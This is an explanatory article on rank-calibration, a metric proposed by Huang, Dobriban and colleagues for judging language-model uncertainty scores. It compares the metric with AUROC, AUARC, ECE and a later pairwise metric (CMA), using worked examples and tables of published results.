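# Edgar Dobriban and rank-calibration for assessing language model uncertainty

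## What is wrong with the usual ways of judging a language model's uncertainty scores?

Rank-calibration is a method for judging the uncertainty scores that researchers attach to the answers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An uncertainty score is a number meant to be high when an answer is unreliable and low when it is reliable. Researchers compute these scores in many ways, so they need a way to tell which work. Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, and seven co-authors proposed rank-calibration in 2024 because they thought the existing ways of judging the scores were faulty.

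Users need uncertainty scores because a language model's wrong answers usually read just like its right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one of them comes with a score that flags its errors, that model is much more useful. They also reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measurement of whether the models' confidence matched their correctness.

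*Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains both the critique and the proposed remedy. It was published in November 2024 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Xinmeng Huang and Shuo Li are its joint first authors, and Osbert Bastani and Dobriban shared the advising. Dobriban and two of the co-authors had already worked on a related problem. In *T-Cal* (2022), Lee, Huang and colleagues built a statistical test of whether a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. They warned that finite datasets make the usual error measure quite noisy, and that it changes with how the analyst groups the predictions.

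### Six measures

The simplest of the six measures that Huang and colleagues examined is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. A language model writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns each token a probability, given the question and the text so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, and NLL is minus its natural logarithm:

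NLL = −ln P(answer | question) = −Σ ln P(token | question, earlier tokens)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has probability 0.684 and a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.38. Adding tokens can never lower the NLL, so long answers tend to be scored as more uncertain than short ones.

NLL attaches to wording, and wording is often beside the point. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" has only one capital of France on offer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore proposed semantic entropy, which works on meanings. They sample several answers to the same question and use a smaller language model to group the answers that imply one another. They then add up the probabilities within each group c:

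semantic entropy = −Σ P(c | question) ln P(c | question)

In their example, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) introduces three more measures, designed for when a company sells access to a model's text but not to its probabilities. These too start from a batch of sampled answers. A small model rates each pair, from 0 to 1, for how far one answer implies the other, and the ratings become the links of a graph whose nodes are the answers. The degree measure is the average disagreement over all pairs. The eigenvalue measure is a soft count of distinct meanings, computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the graph. It was slightly above 2 for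 ten answers to a question about which rock group Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters belonged to, and almost 6 for ten answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier. Eccentricity uses the same matrix to place the answers as points in a space, and measures how widely they scatter around their centre.

The last of the six measures is verbalized confidence. After the model answers, the experimenters show it the question and its answer and ask for its confidence as a percentage. Unlike the other five measures, this number is higher for more reliable answers. It also has a fixed range, so it is a confidence measure.

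NLL and verbalized confidence are assigned to each answer, while semantic entropy and the three graph measures are assigned to the question, so they give a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same value.

### How researchers grade the measures

Grading an uncertainty measure requires knowing how good each answer was. For factual questions, researchers usually compute a correctness score by comparing the answer with a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the reference's length. METEOR also takes word order and fluency into account, and BERT similarity compares a language model's numerical summaries of the two texts. Researchers can also have a second language model rate the answer. All of these methods have biases, and they produce degrees of correctness, while several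 standard metrics for grading uncertainty measures need each answer to be marked right or wrong. Researchers therefore pick a threshold and count every answer that reaches it as right.

Once each answer is labeled right or wrong, the most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect uncertainty measure scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5.

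AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is closer to how uncertainty scores are used in practice. The curve shows how accurate a system's remaining answers are as it refuses a larger share of questions, starting with those where its uncertainty is highest. In one experiment with the LLaMA model on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, Lin and colleagues raised accuracy from 62% to around 90% by keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest degree score.

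The expected calibration error, or ECE, applies to confidence measures. A measure is calibrated if answers given confidence 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. ECE is the average gap from this ideal:

ECE = average of | P(right | confidence C) − C |

In practice, analysts sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. This binning is the grouping that Lee and colleagues warned about.

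### The threshold

In a case study, Huang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo the 11,322 questions in the TriviaQA validation set and scored its answers with ROUGE-L. They computed the AUROC of all six uncertainty measures at a range of ROUGE-L thresholds. The ranking of the measures changed with the threshold, although the questions and answers stayed the same. NLL looked worse than the other measures at thresholds below 0.2 and best at thresholds above 0.8. AUARC results shifted similarly, as did results with other correctness scores and with a Llama 2 model.

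Dobriban and his coauthors see no principled way to set the threshold for counting an answer as correct, and earlier papers set it differently. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3, while Lin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 on a rating by GPT-3.5. The choice matters for one quiz question, which asks for the only two musical notes that have no flats. The reference answer is "C and F", and the model wrote "B and F". Two of the three words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.67, and this wrong answer counts as correct at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.8.

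An invented example shows how a ranking can flip. Four answers have correctness scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Measure X orders them from least to most uncertain as 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, while measure Y orders them as 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1.

| Threshold | Answers counted as right | AUROC of X | AUROC of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.67 |

At a threshold of 0.5, two answers are right and two are wrong, which gives four pairs to compare. X gets one pair wrong because it ranks the 0.3 answer above the 0.6 answer, while Y gets all four right. At 0.8, only the best answer counts as right, which leaves three pairs. X now has a perfect score, while Y gets one pair wrong because it ranks the 0.6 answer above the 0.9 answer. Each measure swaps one pair of neighbours, and the swap lowers AUROC only when the threshold falls between their two scores, because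 AUROC does not compare answers on the same side of the threshold with each other.

How much harm this does depends on the task. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that many fields already have yes-or-no checks, such as unit tests for code or verified final answers in mathematics. Even TriviaQA can be graded without ROUGE. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) graded it by exact match against a list of acceptable answers. The objection is much stronger for summaries or titles, which naturally call for partial credit. It also applies more to how people use AUARC than to AUARC itself. Lin and colleagues note that the accuracy-rejection curve can handle graded correctness by averaging the scores of the remaining answers, and they computed it that way for some of their results.

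### Incompatible scales

Researchers cannot apply ECE, or any other calibration metric that expects a probability, directly to many of the uncertainty measures they want to compare. Degree and eccentricity stay between 0 and 1, but NLL, semantic entropy and the eigenvalue measure have no fixed upper limit. In the GPT-3.5 case study, some semantic entropy values exceeded 100. ECE subtracts a confidence from a probability, so the result for such values would not be useful.

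Only ECE and its relatives have this difficulty. AUROC and AUARC depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm changes neither. ECE can still be used after fitting a function that converts each score into a probability of being right, as Lin and colleagues did for their own measures. But the ECE then describes the score and the fitted function together, so a poor fit could make a good score look bad.

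### The accuracy of the model

Huang and colleagues also want the evaluation of an uncertainty measure not to depend on how good the language model is, since people may later apply the measure to other models. They argue that AUARC does not meet this requirement. If all of a model's answers have correctness scores between 0.9 and 1, AUARC will be high whichever answers the system refuses, so even a worthless measure will score well.

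Figures from Lin and colleagues show how large the effect can be. A random score has an AUARC equal to the model's accuracy, because refusing answers at random leaves the accuracy of the rest unchanged on average. On TriviaQA, this baseline was 87.4% for GPT-3.5 and 25.8% for OPT, an older open model. The maximums, reached by refusing the worst answers first, were 99.1% and 54.7%. One simple measure, the average word overlap among sampled answers, had an AUARC of 94.7% on GPT-3.5 and 45.7% on OPT. It covered about 62% of the distance from baseline to maximum on GPT-3.5 and about 69% on OPT, even though its AUARC was far higher on GPT-3.5.

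The objection to AUARC holds for comparisons across models. AUARC can still be used to rank several uncertainty measures on one model and one set of questions, because its floor and ceiling are the same for all of them. In other comparisons, reporting the floor and ceiling partly fixes the problem.

Dobriban and his coauthors criticize both AUARC and AUROC for depending on how well the model performs, but the criticism is weaker for AUROC. As the paper's appendix implies, an uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 whether the model is right 20% or 95% of the time. Better answers alone raise AUARC but not AUROC. AUROC may still differ between models, because a stronger model's remaining errors could be harder to pick out, and the estimate becomes noisy when there are few errors.

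ECE gets milder treatment. Huang and colleagues grant that it separates confidence from performance to a limited extent, since a very accurate model can still have a high ECE. The work of Yang and colleagues, from June 2026, gives reason to doubt even that much. They begin with a model that attaches the same confidence q to every answer and is right a fraction a of the time. If the model is overconfident, so that q is at least a, then

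ECE = q − a

and every gain in accuracy lowers the error by the same amount. Take two models that always report 95%. One is right 60% of the time and has an ECE of 0.35; the other is right 80% of the time and has an ECE of 0.15. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), falls from 0.36 to 0.18. Neither model's confidence offers any help in telling its good answers from its bad ones.

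For a user who wants to take the percentage literally, the second model is better calibrated, because its 95% is closer to its actual accuracy. But its lower ECE is not evidence that its scores are a better signal about individual answers.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the effect in real models. They compared larger with smaller versions of the same model, and modes with more and less reasoning, on five datasets. Across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE had a correlation of −0.67, so models with a bigger lead in accuracy tended to look better calibrated. They controlled for accuracy in three ways: keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, reweighting the stronger model's answers until its share of correct ones matched the weaker model's, and having both models judge a common pool of answers.

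On TriviaQA, with verbalized confidence, the larger Qwen2.5 model answered 71.7% of questions correctly and the smaller one 41.4%. The larger model also had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), at 20.6 points compared with 32.8. After reweighting, its ECE rose to 40.0, higher than the smaller model's. On the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, their ECEs were nearly equal, at 27.6 for the larger model and 27.0 for the smaller one.

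Across ECE and Brier scores and three ways of obtaining confidence, correcting for accuracy changed the winner in 265 of 720 comparisons. When the study repeatedly resampled the questions, 122 of those reversals persisted in at least 95% of the draws. That smaller count, about one in six comparisons, is safer to rely on. The study tested only open models, and the corrections themselves involve choices. Reweighting, for instance, assumes that the patterns of a model's confidence on right answers and on wrong answers would each stay the same if its accuracy changed. Even so, raw ECE is poor evidence that one model's confidence is more informative than another's when their accuracies are far apart.

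Huang and colleagues used their objections to set requirements for a better metric. It should use graded correctness directly, without an ad hoc threshold, and apply to uncertainty measures with any range of values. Its result should not depend on how well the language model performs, and it should be practical to compute. AUROC needs a threshold, AUARC depends on the model's performance even in its graded form, and ECE does not work for every range of values. Huang and colleagues consider these requirements important, but not necessarily complete.

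## What does rank-calibration require, and how is its error computed?

Huang and colleagues build their metric on the principle that answers with lower uncertainty should be better on average. The principle doesn't require scores to take particular values, so it applies equally to NLL, semantic entropy and a stated percentage. To measure how far a score departs from this principle, they rank the same answers twice, once by uncertainty and once by the average quality of answers at that level of uncertainty, and compare the two rankings.

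### The condition

Let U be the uncertainty of an answer and A its correctness score. The expected correctness at uncertainty u is the average correctness score of the answers whose uncertainty equals u:

reg(u) = E[A | U = u]

If answers with an NLL of 2 have an average ROUGE-L score of 0.6, then reg(2) = 0.6. The average covers the questions in one benchmark and the answers that one model might give. A measure can therefore be rank-calibrated for one model and dataset but not for another.

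An uncertainty measure is rank-calibrated if, for every value u that it takes,

P(U ≤ u) = P(reg(U) ≥ reg(u))

The left side is the share of answers with uncertainty u or lower, and the right side is the share with expected correctness of reg(u) or higher. If a tenth of all answers are in the first group, a tenth must also be in the second. The two sides are equal for every u only if expected correctness falls strictly as uncertainty rises. Raising u to a higher value v adds answers to the left side, so the right side must grow too, which happens only if reg(v) is lower than reg(u).

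Around the same time, in March 2024, Zhang, Liu and colleagues stated nearly the same principle in *LUQ* for answers of a hundred words or more. They want one question to have lower uncertainty than another if and only if the model's responses to it are more factual. This compares individual questions, while rank-calibration compares averages. When answers are simply right or wrong, a rule about individual answers would require every right answer to have lower uncertainty than every wrong one. A rank-calibrated measure may give a wrong answer low uncertainty, provided that wrong answers are less frequent at low uncertainty than at higher uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues call their relation an ideal scenario, and it can fail if a model has learned more false than true material about a subject. They tested their scores with ordinary correlation coefficients and did not turn the principle into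 a new metric.

The rank-calibration error, or RCE, is the average gap between the two sides of the condition:

RCE = E | P(reg(U′) ≥ reg(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U) |

Here U is the uncertainty of a randomly chosen answer, and U′ is the uncertainty of a second answer drawn independently. For each U, the two probabilities give the answer's position in the two rankings. The RCE is the average distance between these positions, and is ideally zero. For a confidence measure C, where higher values are better, C′ ≥ C replaces U′ ≤ U.

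As with AUROC, only the order of the uncertainty values matters. The formula averages the correctness scores, so the metric needs no threshold for them.

### Estimating the error from data

Nobody knows reg(u) exactly, and most values of a continuous score occur only once in a dataset. Huang and colleagues therefore group answers with similar uncertainty:

1. Sort the answers by uncertainty and cut the list into bins of equal size. The paper uses 20 bins, which puts about 566 TriviaQA answers in each.
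2. Compute each bin's mean uncertainty and mean correctness.
3. For each bin, find the share of the other bins whose mean uncertainty is no higher, and the share whose mean correctness is no lower.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two shares, and average it over the answers.

An invented example with five bins shows the arithmetic.

| Bin, from least to most uncertain | Mean correctness | Share of other bins with no higher uncertainty | Share of other bins with no lower correctness | Gap |
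|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bins 2 and 3 are in the wrong order. Each is one place out of a possible four from where it should be, a gap of 0.25. The other three bins have a gap of 0, so the RCE, which is the average of the five gaps, is 0.10.

Huang and colleagues also draw the result as a bar chart, which they call an indication diagram. The horizontal axis shows the uncertainty percentile, and the height of each bar shows the percentile of expected correctness. For a rank-calibrated measure, the tops of the bars lie on a line falling from the upper left to the lower right. In the example, the bars would have heights of 100%, 50%, 75%, 25% and 0%, while the line passes through 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. The second bar falls short of the line because the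 measure is too optimistic there, giving the answers a lower uncertainty than their quality warrants. The third bar rises above the line because the measure is too pessimistic. Unlike the single number, the diagram shows where the errors occur, which is useful because a user may care more about misplaced answers at the confident end than in the middle.

### How it relates to ordinary calibration

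Huang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that rank-calibration and calibration are closely linked when answers are either right or wrong. If an uncertainty measure is rank-calibrated, exactly one strictly decreasing function turns it into a calibrated confidence measure. Conversely, any strictly decreasing function of a calibrated confidence measure is a rank-calibrated uncertainty measure.

The function in the first half is reg itself. Suppose that NLL takes only the values 0.4, 1.5 and 6, and that the model is right 90%, 60% and 20% of the time at these values. Replacing each NLL with its percentage gives a confidence measure. This measure is calibrated because answers with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise for 0.6 and 0.2. Since NLL is rank-calibrated in this example, the percentages fall as NLL rises, so no two NLL values get the same confidence.

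A calibrated confidence equals the expected correctness, so ranking answers by a decreasing function of it puts them in the reverse order of their expected correctness, as rank-calibration requires.

A rank-calibrated measure ranks answers correctly by expected correctness, but its values may not match the probability that an answer is right. Converting the values to probabilities requires graded answers, which are used to estimate reg, the expected correctness at each uncertainty level. If the grading allows partial credit, the same conversion gives an expected correctness score instead of a probability.

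RCE and ECE are no longer linked when both are above zero. Proposition 1 in the same paper shows that for any two numbers above 0 and up to 1/2, some confidence measure has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE. The proof uses confidence measures that contain no information about whether the model is right, so its accuracy is the same at every level of confidence. That accuracy is 1/2 plus the desired ECE. The stated confidences average 1/2 and never exceed the accuracy, so they fall short of it by the desired ECE on average.

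When expected correctness is the same at every confidence level, the RCE depends only on ties in confidence. Each answer's gap is the share of answers with strictly lower confidence, and the average gap is half the probability that two randomly chosen answers have different confidences. If a model is right 70% of the time and reports 40% confidence on a random half of its answers and 60% on the rest, its ECE is 0.2 and its RCE is 0.25. If its confidences are instead spread evenly from 30% to 70%, the ECE is still 0.2, but the RCE rises to 0.5.

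The proposition shows that neither error can substitute for the other. Its proof also shows a weakness of RCE, which ranges from 1/2 to nearly 0 across confidence measures that are all equally worthless. For example, if a random 90% of answers have one confidence and the other 10% have another, the RCE is only 0.09.

### What the ranks leave out

Huang and colleagues calculate the RCE of an uninformative continuous score in their paper. The other cases below are invented, and their calculations are not from the paper.

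RCE does not depend on the size of differences in quality. In the five-bin example, changing the two misplaced averages from 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.799 and 0.8 leaves the RCE at 0.10, although the mistake now hardly matters. An RCE of zero also does not show that a score is useful. If expected correctness falls steadily from 0.701 for the most certain answers to 0.700 for the least certain, the RCE is 0, but refusing the most uncertain half of the questions would improve the average answer by less than 0.001. This limitation accompanies the independence from model performance that Huang and colleagues wanted, under which a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 should count the same as a fall from 0.3 to 0.2.

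A useless score and an exactly reversed one also have the same RCE if no two answers have the same uncertainty. For the useless score, expected correctness is constant, so the correctness side of the formula is always 1, while the uncertainty side is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average gap is therefore 1/2. For the reversed score, expected correctness rises with uncertainty, so an answer at uncertainty percentile p has a gap of |1 − 2p|, which also averages 1/2. Flipping the reversed score's sign would make it perfectly rank-calibrated. When each answer is graded as either right or wrong, AUROC distinguishes the two scores, because the useless score gets 0.5 and the reversed score falls below that.

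A more serious problem comes from the requirement that expected correctness fall strictly. Imagine a model that is right 95% of the time and a score that places every right answer below every wrong one, again without ties. Its AUROC is 1, and nobody could ask more of it for catching errors. But expected correctness is flat at 1 across the first 95% of answers. All of them have the same position by correctness, while their positions by uncertainty range from 0 to 0.95. The RCE comes to 0.45, almost as bad as for a useless score. For a model with accuracy a, the general result is

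RCE = (a² + (1 − a)²) / 2

which gives 0.25 at an accuracy of 50%. If the score had only two values, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, its RCE would be 0.

This result is defensible because the score varies among equally good answers, and a user who read meaning into that variation would be misled. The variation does no harm, though, to a user who wants errors flagged. The example also weakens the claim that RCE is separate from model performance, since a score that perfectly sorts right answers from wrong ones has a different RCE at each level of model accuracy. Huang and colleagues state the claim cautiously, writing that RCE is "not directly tied" to how well the model performs. Partial credit makes it less likely that correctness stays exactly constant over a range of scores, but a strong model on an easy benchmark could come close to that.

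Avoiding a threshold still leaves some arbitrary choices about correctness. Suppose every answer in one bin has a ROUGE-L score of 0.5, while in another bin 45% of answers score 1 and the rest score 0. The first bin has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45. Squaring all the scores would keep the individual answers in the same order, but the averages would become 0.25 and 0.45, reversing the order of the bins. Rank-calibration error (RCE) therefore depends on the distances between correctness scores as well as their order, and ROUGE-L was not designed so that two half-matching answers are worth one perfect answer.

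### Where the estimate departs from the definition

The binned estimate can be far from the quantity in the definition, in either direction.

| Uncertainty score | RCE by the definition | Typical estimate with 20 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative, no ties | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Exactly reversed, no ties | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| The same value for every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected correctness falls from 0.701 to 0.700 | 0 | about 0.35 |

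When a score is uninformative, the bins have the same expected correctness but their sample averages differ by luck. Ranking the bins by correctness then amounts to shuffling them. With B bins in random order, the average gap is

(B + 1) / (3B)

or 0.35 for 20 bins. Collecting more answers does not bring the estimate closer to 0.5, because it shrinks the differences between the averages without removing their random order. Chance also moves the result around, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an estimate anywhere from 0.25 to 0.45 is what one would expect from a score with no information in it.

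This makes RCE awkward to interpret, because its chance level depends on the number of bins. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses ten bins, for which the chance level is 0.37. The metric that Walz, Eberl and Gneiting propose in *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) always gives random scores a value of 1/2, which they count as an advantage.

In the last row of the table, noise brings the estimate closer than the definition to what a user would think of the score. With 566 answers in a bin and about 70% of them right, the share of right answers varies by about two percentage points through luck alone. This is much larger than the true difference of a tenth of a point, so the bins come out in nearly random order. The estimate therefore rates the score as useless, while the definition rates it as perfect.

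Ties have the opposite effect. If a score has the same value for every answer, both sides of the definition equal 1 and the RCE is 0. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because a model that reports its overall accuracy on every answer is perfectly calibrated. But estimating the RCE requires dividing the identical values arbitrarily among 20 equal bins. Every bin then has the same mean uncertainty, and because ties count in full, every bin ranks at 100% by uncertainty. The bins' ranks by correctness are still spread from 0 to 1, so the average gap between the two ranks is 0.5.

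Large groups of answers with tied scores are more common than completely constant scores. Of the 49 TriviaQA answers listed in the paper's appendix, nearly all share an eccentricity percentile of 0.999, and about half share a degree percentile of 0.761. If half of all answers have the same uncertainty and the rest are perfectly ordered, the RCE is 0 by definition, but the 20-bin estimate is around 0.12. The estimate can therefore penalize measures with few distinct values relative to NLL, which rarely has ties.

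Small samples also seem to raise the RCE estimate. Huang and colleagues recomputed the RCE of their six measures for GPT-3.5 on 20% of TriviaQA, using two correctness scores. All 12 estimates were higher than on the full dataset; for NLL with ROUGE-L, the estimate rose from 0.038 to 0.061. They describe the results as fairly stable for moderately large datasets, but one would expect a consistent increase if noise swaps neighbouring bins that are really in the correct order.

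Using fewer bins would reduce this noise but hide any disorder inside a bin. ECE has a similar, better-studied problem. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), too few bins make the estimated ECE too low and too many make it too high. No comparable theory supports the choice of 20 bins for RCE. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the estimate lacks a thorough statistical analysis, and a later review, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), makes the same point. Meanwhile, a simple check is to shuffle the uncertainty values among the answers many times and recompute the RCE each time. The results show what chance alone would produce with the same bins, sample size and ties.

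## What did the experiments find, and does another metric agree?

Huang and colleagues tested the six uncertainty measures on Meta's Llama-2-7b, Llama-2-7b-chat (a version trained further to follow instructions), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. All three models are now outdated, so the results are more useful for judging the metric than for choosing an uncertainty measure today. NLL had the lowest RCE in most settings. When other statisticians re-analysed the same data with a different metric, they often found that a different measure did best.

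### The design

The models answered questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of 3,600 questions that people had typed into Google. They also answered 10,570 questions from SQuAD, a reading test in which the prompt includes a passage with the answer. GPT-3.5 also wrote titles for 1,000 papers about COVID-19 from their abstracts, a task called Meadow.

The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.6 for the Llama models and 1.0 for GPT-3.5, with some extra runs at other values. The results tables score correctness with ROUGE-L, METEOR, BERT similarity and ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order. To see how much chance affects the results, the team randomly resampled each dataset 20 times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the RCE.

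These are the mean RCEs with ROUGE-L, for six of the ten combinations of model and dataset. Lower is better.

| Model and dataset | NLL | Semantic entropy | Degree | Eigenvalue | Eccentricity | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.487 |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD | 0.037 | 0.100 | 0.270 | 0.269 | 0.222 | 0.168 |
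| GPT-3.5, Meadow | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.278 | 0.289 |
| Llama-2-chat, TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.141 | – |
| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 0.206 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.305 | – |

NLL has the lowest RCE in six of the ten combinations, including all four with GPT-3.5. Degree or eigenvalue has the lowest RCE in the other four, all with Llama models. Among these four, the gap is largest for the base Llama-2 model on TriviaQA, where the RCE is 0.206 for NLL and 0.026 for degree. One possible reason is that a base model often keeps writing after it has answered, and every extra token raises the NLL.

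Some of the higher values are no better than chance, which with 20 bins is about 0.35, give or take 0.1. Eccentricity and verbalized confidence both fall in that range on Meadow, as does eccentricity for the base Llama-2 model.

Verbalized confidence on Natural Questions has an even worse RCE of 0.487, with a standard deviation of only 0.006 across resamples. GPT-3.5 probably stated nearly the same percentage for almost every answer. A constant score has an estimated RCE of 0.5 regardless of how good the answers are, which would also explain the small variation. If even 5% of the answers had lower percentages and were in fact worse, the estimate would drop to about 0.45. This explanation is inferred from the numbers and is not a finding of Huang and colleagues.

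The results on Meadow are the best argument for a metric without a threshold. On TriviaQA, most ROUGE-L scores are close to 0 or 1, so many thresholds divide the answers in much the same way. On Meadow, where the answers are titles, the scores are spread over the whole range, and the AUROC of each uncertainty measure depends heavily on the threshold. RCE doesn't need a threshold, and NLL has the lowest RCE on Meadow with all four correctness scores.

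### How robust are the rankings?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the measures is robust to the choice of correctness score. As an example of stable values, their appendix gives NLL's RCE for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA as 0.065 with BERT similarity, 0.054 with METEOR, 0.037 with ROUGE-L and 0.039 with ROUGE-1. But the paper's full table of results lists those four numbers under SQuAD, and lists 0.039, 0.146, 0.038 and 0.039 under TriviaQA.

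The same passage places verbalized confidence among the consistently better measures on TriviaQA. In the table, however, it ranks worst or second worst on TriviaQA with every correctness score, and third on SQuAD with three of the four. The passage therefore seems to describe the SQuAD results but mislabel them as TriviaQA.

The correct figures weaken the claim of robustness. Switching from ROUGE-L to METEOR on TriviaQA nearly quadruples NLL's RCE and raises semantic entropy's from 0.059 to 0.209, moving it from second place to last. Degree and eigenvalue, both at 0.131, beat NLL under METEOR. Their lead is small compared with the variation between resamples, but it is clear at temperature 1.5, where degree has an RCE of 0.059 and NLL has 0.119.

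Temperature also affects how the measures rank. With ROUGE-L on TriviaQA, NLL has the lowest RCE at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 (0.041, 0.038 and 0.034). Over the same range, degree improves from 0.210 to 0.059 and semantic entropy worsens from 0.050 to 0.104, so degree is worse than semantic entropy at 0.5 but better at 1.5.

The estimates rise as the sample shrinks, but with ROUGE-L the six measures keep the same order whether the team used all of TriviaQA or only 80%, 40% or 20% of it, except that degree and eigenvalue tie at 20%.

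Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the measures' rankings sometimes fluctuate, so they suggest averaging each measure's rank over many settings and testing whether the averages differ. However, their averages include repeated resamples of each dataset. Resamples of the same questions are not independent trials, so the test can make a small difference look conclusive.

### A metric that compares individual answers

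Walz and colleagues re-analysed the data with their own metric, the coefficient of monotone association, or CMA. They first posted their paper in October 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Like AUROC, CMA compares answers in pairs, but it does not need a threshold. For each pair with different correctness scores, an uncertainty measure earns 1 point if the better answer has the lower uncertainty, half a point if the uncertainties are equal, and nothing otherwise. CMA is a weighted average of these points. The weight of a pair is the distance between the two answers when all answers are ranked by correctness:

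CMA = Σ (rank gap × points) / Σ (rank gap)

A perfect ordering scores 1, a random one 1/2 and a reversed one 0.

In the earlier example, four answers had correctness scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. AUROC was higher for measure Y at a threshold of 0.5 and for measure X at 0.8. The rank gaps of the six pairs of answers add up to 10. X puts the answers scoring 0.6 and 0.3 in the wrong order, while Y does the same with those scoring 0.9 and 0.6. Each mistake has a rank gap of 1, so both measures have a CMA of 0.9.

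CMA is closely related to AUROC. If answers are simply right or wrong, the two are equal. For a continuous correctness score, Walz and colleagues prove that CMA is a weighted average of the AUROCs at all possible thresholds:

CMA = 6 ∫ α(1 − α) AUROC(α) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Here AUROC(α) is the AUROC when the worst fraction α of the answers count as wrong and the rest as right. CMA gives the most weight to thresholds that split the answers in half. It uses only the order of the correctness scores, so squaring them all leaves it unchanged but can change the RCE.

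Walz and colleagues also supply significance tests, which RCE lacks. One test checks whether a measure orders answers better than chance. Another compares two uncertainty measures on the same answers, dividing the difference in their results by its standard error. The standard error accounts for the correlation between the measures, since an unusual set of questions may raise or lower both results. For right-or-wrong grading, this is essentially the DeLong test, long used to compare AUROCs. In simulations with two equally good predictors, the test's false-positive rate was about what it should be, even with only 50 observations.

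CMA depends on how well a measure orders individual answers, while RCE compares the order of averages. Suppose a model's answers are split equally among low, medium and high uncertainty, and are right 90%, 60% and 20% of the time, respectively. The RCE is 0, because average accuracy falls as uncertainty rises. The CMA is only 0.82, because some low-uncertainty answers are wrong and some high-uncertainty ones are right.

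### Where the two metrics agree

The re-analysis covers three models, three datasets, four correctness scores and five uncertainty measures, for a total of 180 configurations. It leaves out Meadow and verbalized confidence. Walz and colleagues plotted CMA against RCE for all the configurations and judged the two only loosely related. A good measure has a low RCE and a high CMA. For a closer comparison, these are the published values with ROUGE-L for three of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

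| Measure | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA: RCE | CMA | Llama-2, TriviaQA: RCE | CMA | Llama-2, SQuAD: RCE | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.038 | 0.783 | 0.206 | 0.547 | 0.187 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.791 | 0.051 | 0.672 | 0.332 | 0.455 |
| Degree | 0.126 | 0.780 | 0.026 | 0.700 | 0.139 | 0.453 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.129 | 0.778 | 0.033 | 0.694 | 0.150 | 0.452 |
| Eccentricity | 0.151 | 0.749 | 0.305 | 0.528 | 0.359 | 0.497 |

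For the base Llama-2 model on TriviaQA, the two metrics rank all five measures in the same order. They agree much less elsewhere. With ROUGE-L, the same measure ranks best on both metrics in only three of the nine combinations.

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, semantic entropy's CMA is 0.008 higher than NLL's. The difference is statistically significant at the 1% level, but with over 11,000 answers, even a difference this small can be. More puzzlingly, Degree has almost the same CMA as NLL, even though its RCE is more than three times as high.

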